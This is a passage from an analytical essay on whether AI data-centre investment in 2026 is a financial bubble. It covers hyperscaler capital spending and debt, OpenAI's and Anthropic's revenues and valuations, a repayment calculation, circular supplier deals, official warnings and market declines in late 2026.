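The AI column is not strictly comparable with the others. Some of the $730 billion goes on warehouses or buildings outside the United States, which makes the share too high, but the figure also omits other companies' spending. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Spending may not have peaked in 2026. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), which would be about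 3.5% of American output.

Companies are funding a growing share of AI investment with debt. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts their share of new bonds from financially sound companies worldwide at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

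Bonds are only part of what the hyperscalers owe. The Bank of England puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that have not started and other obligations. Companies can often renegotiate such promises, but otherwise they must pay even if enthusiasm has faded, as railway investors had to pay the unpaid part of their shares.

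The labs' revenue has also grown very fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and both companies' revenue grew by nearly 50% from the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was $81 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

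| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Latest run rate | About $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Valuation divided by run rate | 25 | 18.5 |

Run rates deserve some suspicion, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. If a cloud company sells $100 worth of a lab's service and keeps $20, one lab could report $100 and another $80. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. Six weeks later, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reported that the figure had come down to about $50 billion, partly for accounting reasons. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November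 and that OpenAI's quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections. Both reports come from small outlets, but if they are right, the September figure was about 40% too high.

Cisco traded at around 30 times its yearly sales at its peak in March 2000, so the labs' valuations are somewhat lower relative to sales than the most famous overvaluation of that boom. The labs are growing much faster than Cisco was, but Cisco was making healthy profits at its peak. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, before counting $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC.

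### What the spending would have to earn

Odlyzko's complaint about the railway investors was that they did not do the arithmetic. For AI, a rough version needs five assumptions:

- Three quarters of the four companies' 2026 spending, or about $550 billion, is for AI.
- As at Alphabet, 65% of it buys equipment that lasts six years.
- The other 35% pays for buildings that last 20 years, a guess within Alphabet's range.
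- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- Half of each dollar that customers pay goes on electricity, staff and research, and the other half is available to repay the investment.

The yearly payment that repays a sum *P* over *n* years at a rate *r* is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*), the formula banks use for mortgages. For every $100 spent, repaying the $65 that went to equipment takes $14.92 a year and repaying the $35 that went to buildings takes $4.11, about $19 in all. On $550 billion, this is $105 billion a year. Only half the revenue is available for these payments, so customers have to pay about $209 billion a year to justify what the companies spent in 2026.

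The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful.

| Useful life of the equipment | Yearly revenue needed for the 2026 spending |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 billion |
| 6 years | $209 billion |
| 9 years | $169 billion |

A chip that still runs after three years can earn little if newer chips do the same work with a quarter of the electricity.

If the companies kept spending at the 2026 level through 2031, they would be paying off six years' worth of equipment at the same time, and would need about $1.26 trillion in revenue a year. That is nearly ten times the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which total $131 billion. To reach it in five years, revenue would have to grow by about 57% a year. Both labs have been growing much faster than this, but few companies of their size have kept up that rate for five years. The true gap is smaller than a factor of ten, because the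 labs' run rates leave out what Microsoft earns from AI in office software and what Meta earns from better-aimed advertisements. But the companies also plan to spend more each year, which would raise the revenue required.

A good office assistant that never came close to AGI might earn the required $1.26 trillion, which is about 1% of world output, or around 2% of what the world pays in wages. If Bank of America's figure for 2027 were kept up for six years, the requirement would be about $2 trillion.

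Other forecasts are gloomier. Fakti.bg cites Axios for an estimate that companies could spend up to $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, against revenue of at most $3.6 trillion. Part of that shortfall is due to timing, since a data centre that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. But chips with six-year lives leave companies little time to recover their investment.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

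Some of the revenue in this boom comes from circular deals, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products.

When a chipmaker invests in its own customer, the deal makes its results look better in good times and deepens its losses in bad times. Suppose a chipmaker buys a tenth of an AI lab for $10 billion, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and a gross profit of $7 billion, though it has $3 billion less cash than before. If the lab thrives, the chipmaker has acquired a valuable stake for a net $3 billion. If the lab fails, the stake becomes worthless, which wipes out the reported profit and leaves the chipmaker with a $3 billion loss. It also loses a customer whose orders its shareholders had been counting on.

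Deals of this kind are now very large. According to Nairametrics, in February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI, which runs on Nvidia's chips, and Amazon committed $50 billion. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that when Anthropic listed in November, a group including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion, and that Anthropic gets its computing from several of these companies. The offering totaled $107.3 billion, so partners and suppliers provided about a quarter of it.

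*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and in exchange the AI companies promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue. If the companies spend all this money on meeting those promises, they still need $450 billion to cover the rest and $650 billion to repay the debt. Customers or new investors would have to provide that $1.1 trillion, plus interest.

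Suppliers also financed their customers during the telecoms boom. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to a young network company called WinStar, largely so that WinStar could buy Lucent's equipment. WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent wrote off much of what it had lent. The AI labs are stronger customers than WinStar was, because their sales are growing quickly. But outsiders find it hard to tell how much of its growth a supplier has funded itself. The European Central Bank has complained of the "opaqueness" of AI debt and its circular links, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

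Suppliers can legitimately finance their customers, as carmakers have done for a century by lending money to car buyers. This becomes dangerous when a supplier depends on a few borrowers who would all get into trouble for the same reason.

### What executives and officials say

Several people who are paying for the boom have called it a bubble. Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were "overexcited" about AI, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He expected someone to lose a phenomenal amount of money. OpenAI's valuation has since risen from about $300 billion to $1.25 trillion, so his warning evidently did not deter the company's own investors.

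In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told a conference in Turin that AI was in an "industrial bubble". He said that industrial bubbles, such as the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, leave useful inventions behind, unlike financial bubbles such as the one in American housing. This is close to Perez's view, and the history of the railways supports it, although railway investors who lost two thirds of their money did not get it back. The view also suits Bezos, whose company owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and can survive a crash that would ruin smaller rivals.

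A month later Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told the BBC that there were "elements of irrationality" in the boom and that no company, including his, would be immune if the bubble burst. On 29 October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, their worst day ever, after its quarterly earnings missed expectations. Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were worried about slower growth in its search business and the cost of the data centres.

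These remarks go against the speakers' interests more than most of what executives say about AI, since talk of a bubble can frighten investors. They are still weak evidence, because chief executives know a good deal about their own companies' orders but not much about what shares in general should cost.

Central bankers have less commercial interest in AI than the companies selling it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) said American share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. On 9 November 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, spoke of a possible "asset price bubble in AI", which might burst if companies proved overvalued or returns took longer than investors expect. According to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*, he also called himself an optimist about AI because it could raise productivity growth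 in many economies.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that companies are financing AI in a way that is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. It also says that the abilities of the most advanced AI have continued to grow since July, particularly in agents, which is consistent with its concerns about financing.

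The IMF estimates that if disappointing profits or productivity gains caused AI investment and share prices to fall sharply, world output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). IMF officials did not think even this would cause a global recession. They also noted "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than companies have assumed. If so, investors could lose a great deal because progress took less money than expected, which would hardly be evidence that AGI is far away.

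Official warnings are biased too. Central bank staff have good reason to warn too often, because people blame the bank for missing a crash but soon forget a false alarm. This is a reason to discount the strong language in their warnings and look at their figures, which are alarming enough.

### The case against a bubble

People who think the boom is sound usually point to revenue. The internet companies of 1999 often had almost none, whereas Anthropic's has grown twelvefold in a year. The company had 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. It is hard to believe that all of these customers are wasting money on fashionable software, although businesses sometimes do. Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing, however, from more than 140% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to about 47% between the second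 and third.

Optimists also say that large, profitable companies are paying for the data centres out of their own earnings, unlike the telecoms companies, which borrowed. This was true in 2025 and is now only just true. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies generated $498 billion of cash from their operations and put $496.7 billion into capital spending, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same period of 2025, they spent $257.4 billion of $401.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

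In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capital projects than they took in from operations, while Microsoft spent less. It was Meta's first such quarter since it went public in 2012, according to Finance.ua. The companies' profits are still at record levels, partly because they spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. If the servers wear out or become obsolete sooner than the companies assume, current profits are overstated.

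The optimists' strongest point is that data centres are full. "We still have demand that exceeds supply", Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October, after revenue at its cloud business Azure had grown by 48%. In 2001, by contrast, nearly all the new fibre lay idle. Full data centres are good evidence that people want AI at today's prices, but it is less clear that they would want as much of it at prices that covered the cost. On an adjusted basis, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. That ratio somewhat overstates how far its prices fall short of the cost of serving today's customers, because much of the spending goes on developing future models, but competition makes it difficult for any lab to stop developing them.

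NDTV Profit's columnist argues that this boom has raised earnings as well as share prices. After its fall, Nvidia's shares were cheaper relative to its profits than those of many Indian software companies, whereas Cisco's shares were very expensive by that measure in 2000. This is reassuring only if Nvidia's profits last, and they come largely from the disputed AI spending. He expects the circular deals to unwind in 2027. He thinks the best investments will then be companies that use AI well, as Coca-Cola used refrigeration, while the makers of AI will end up more like railways and electricity suppliers.

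### Markets in November and December 2026

American shares peaked on 6 October. By about 20 November the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, had fallen 11.6%, and the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. Shares in companies that supply data centres did much worse. According to Fakti.bg's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, Nvidia was down 48% from its 2026 peak, the memory-chip maker Micron was down 53%, and Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, had lost 60% since January. The Journal's James Mackintosh called this a "mini-bubble" that had already burst, and said that nobody could yet tell whether the larger one around AI was deflating too.

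Doubts about AI's usefulness do not explain all of the fall. Interest rates were rising, which makes borrowing more expensive and distant profits less valuable. Voters backed local measures against data centres in the November elections, and Nvidia lost its chief executive in the same month. Doubts about whether the spending would pay off had been growing before any of this happened.

Anthropic offered its shares at $83, above the range it had first announced. The shares fell 8.5% to $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading, but were still about 7% above the offer price. Armina Rosenberg, a fund manager who had applied for shares, said beforehand that one successful listing would not settle whether AI companies could justify their valuations.

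By 26 November prices had partly recovered, though the Bank of England still thought some valuations were "stretched", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq fell nearly another 2% and Nvidia fell 7.36%, as investors again asked whether AI sales could cover infrastructure costs, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

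The dot-com crash is a poor guide to what the market will do next, but it does show that a few weeks of price changes are weak evidence. By the end of 2000 the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 15% from its peak, not much more than it fell this autumn, and it went on to lose almost half its value. The Nasdaq rose by about 40% in the spring of 2001 and then fell to new lows. Many other falls of 10 or 15% did not lead to a crash.

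A long slump could still affect when AGI arrives, because the labs pay for much of their research with investors' money. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion this autumn but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. At its third-quarter rate, $15 billion would cover its losses for about four months, though it may have a good deal left from the $122 billion it raised in March. Anthropic raised $107 billion two days before the Nasdaq gave up its gains for the year. That is about an eighth of the nearly $900 billion Anthropic has committed to spend.
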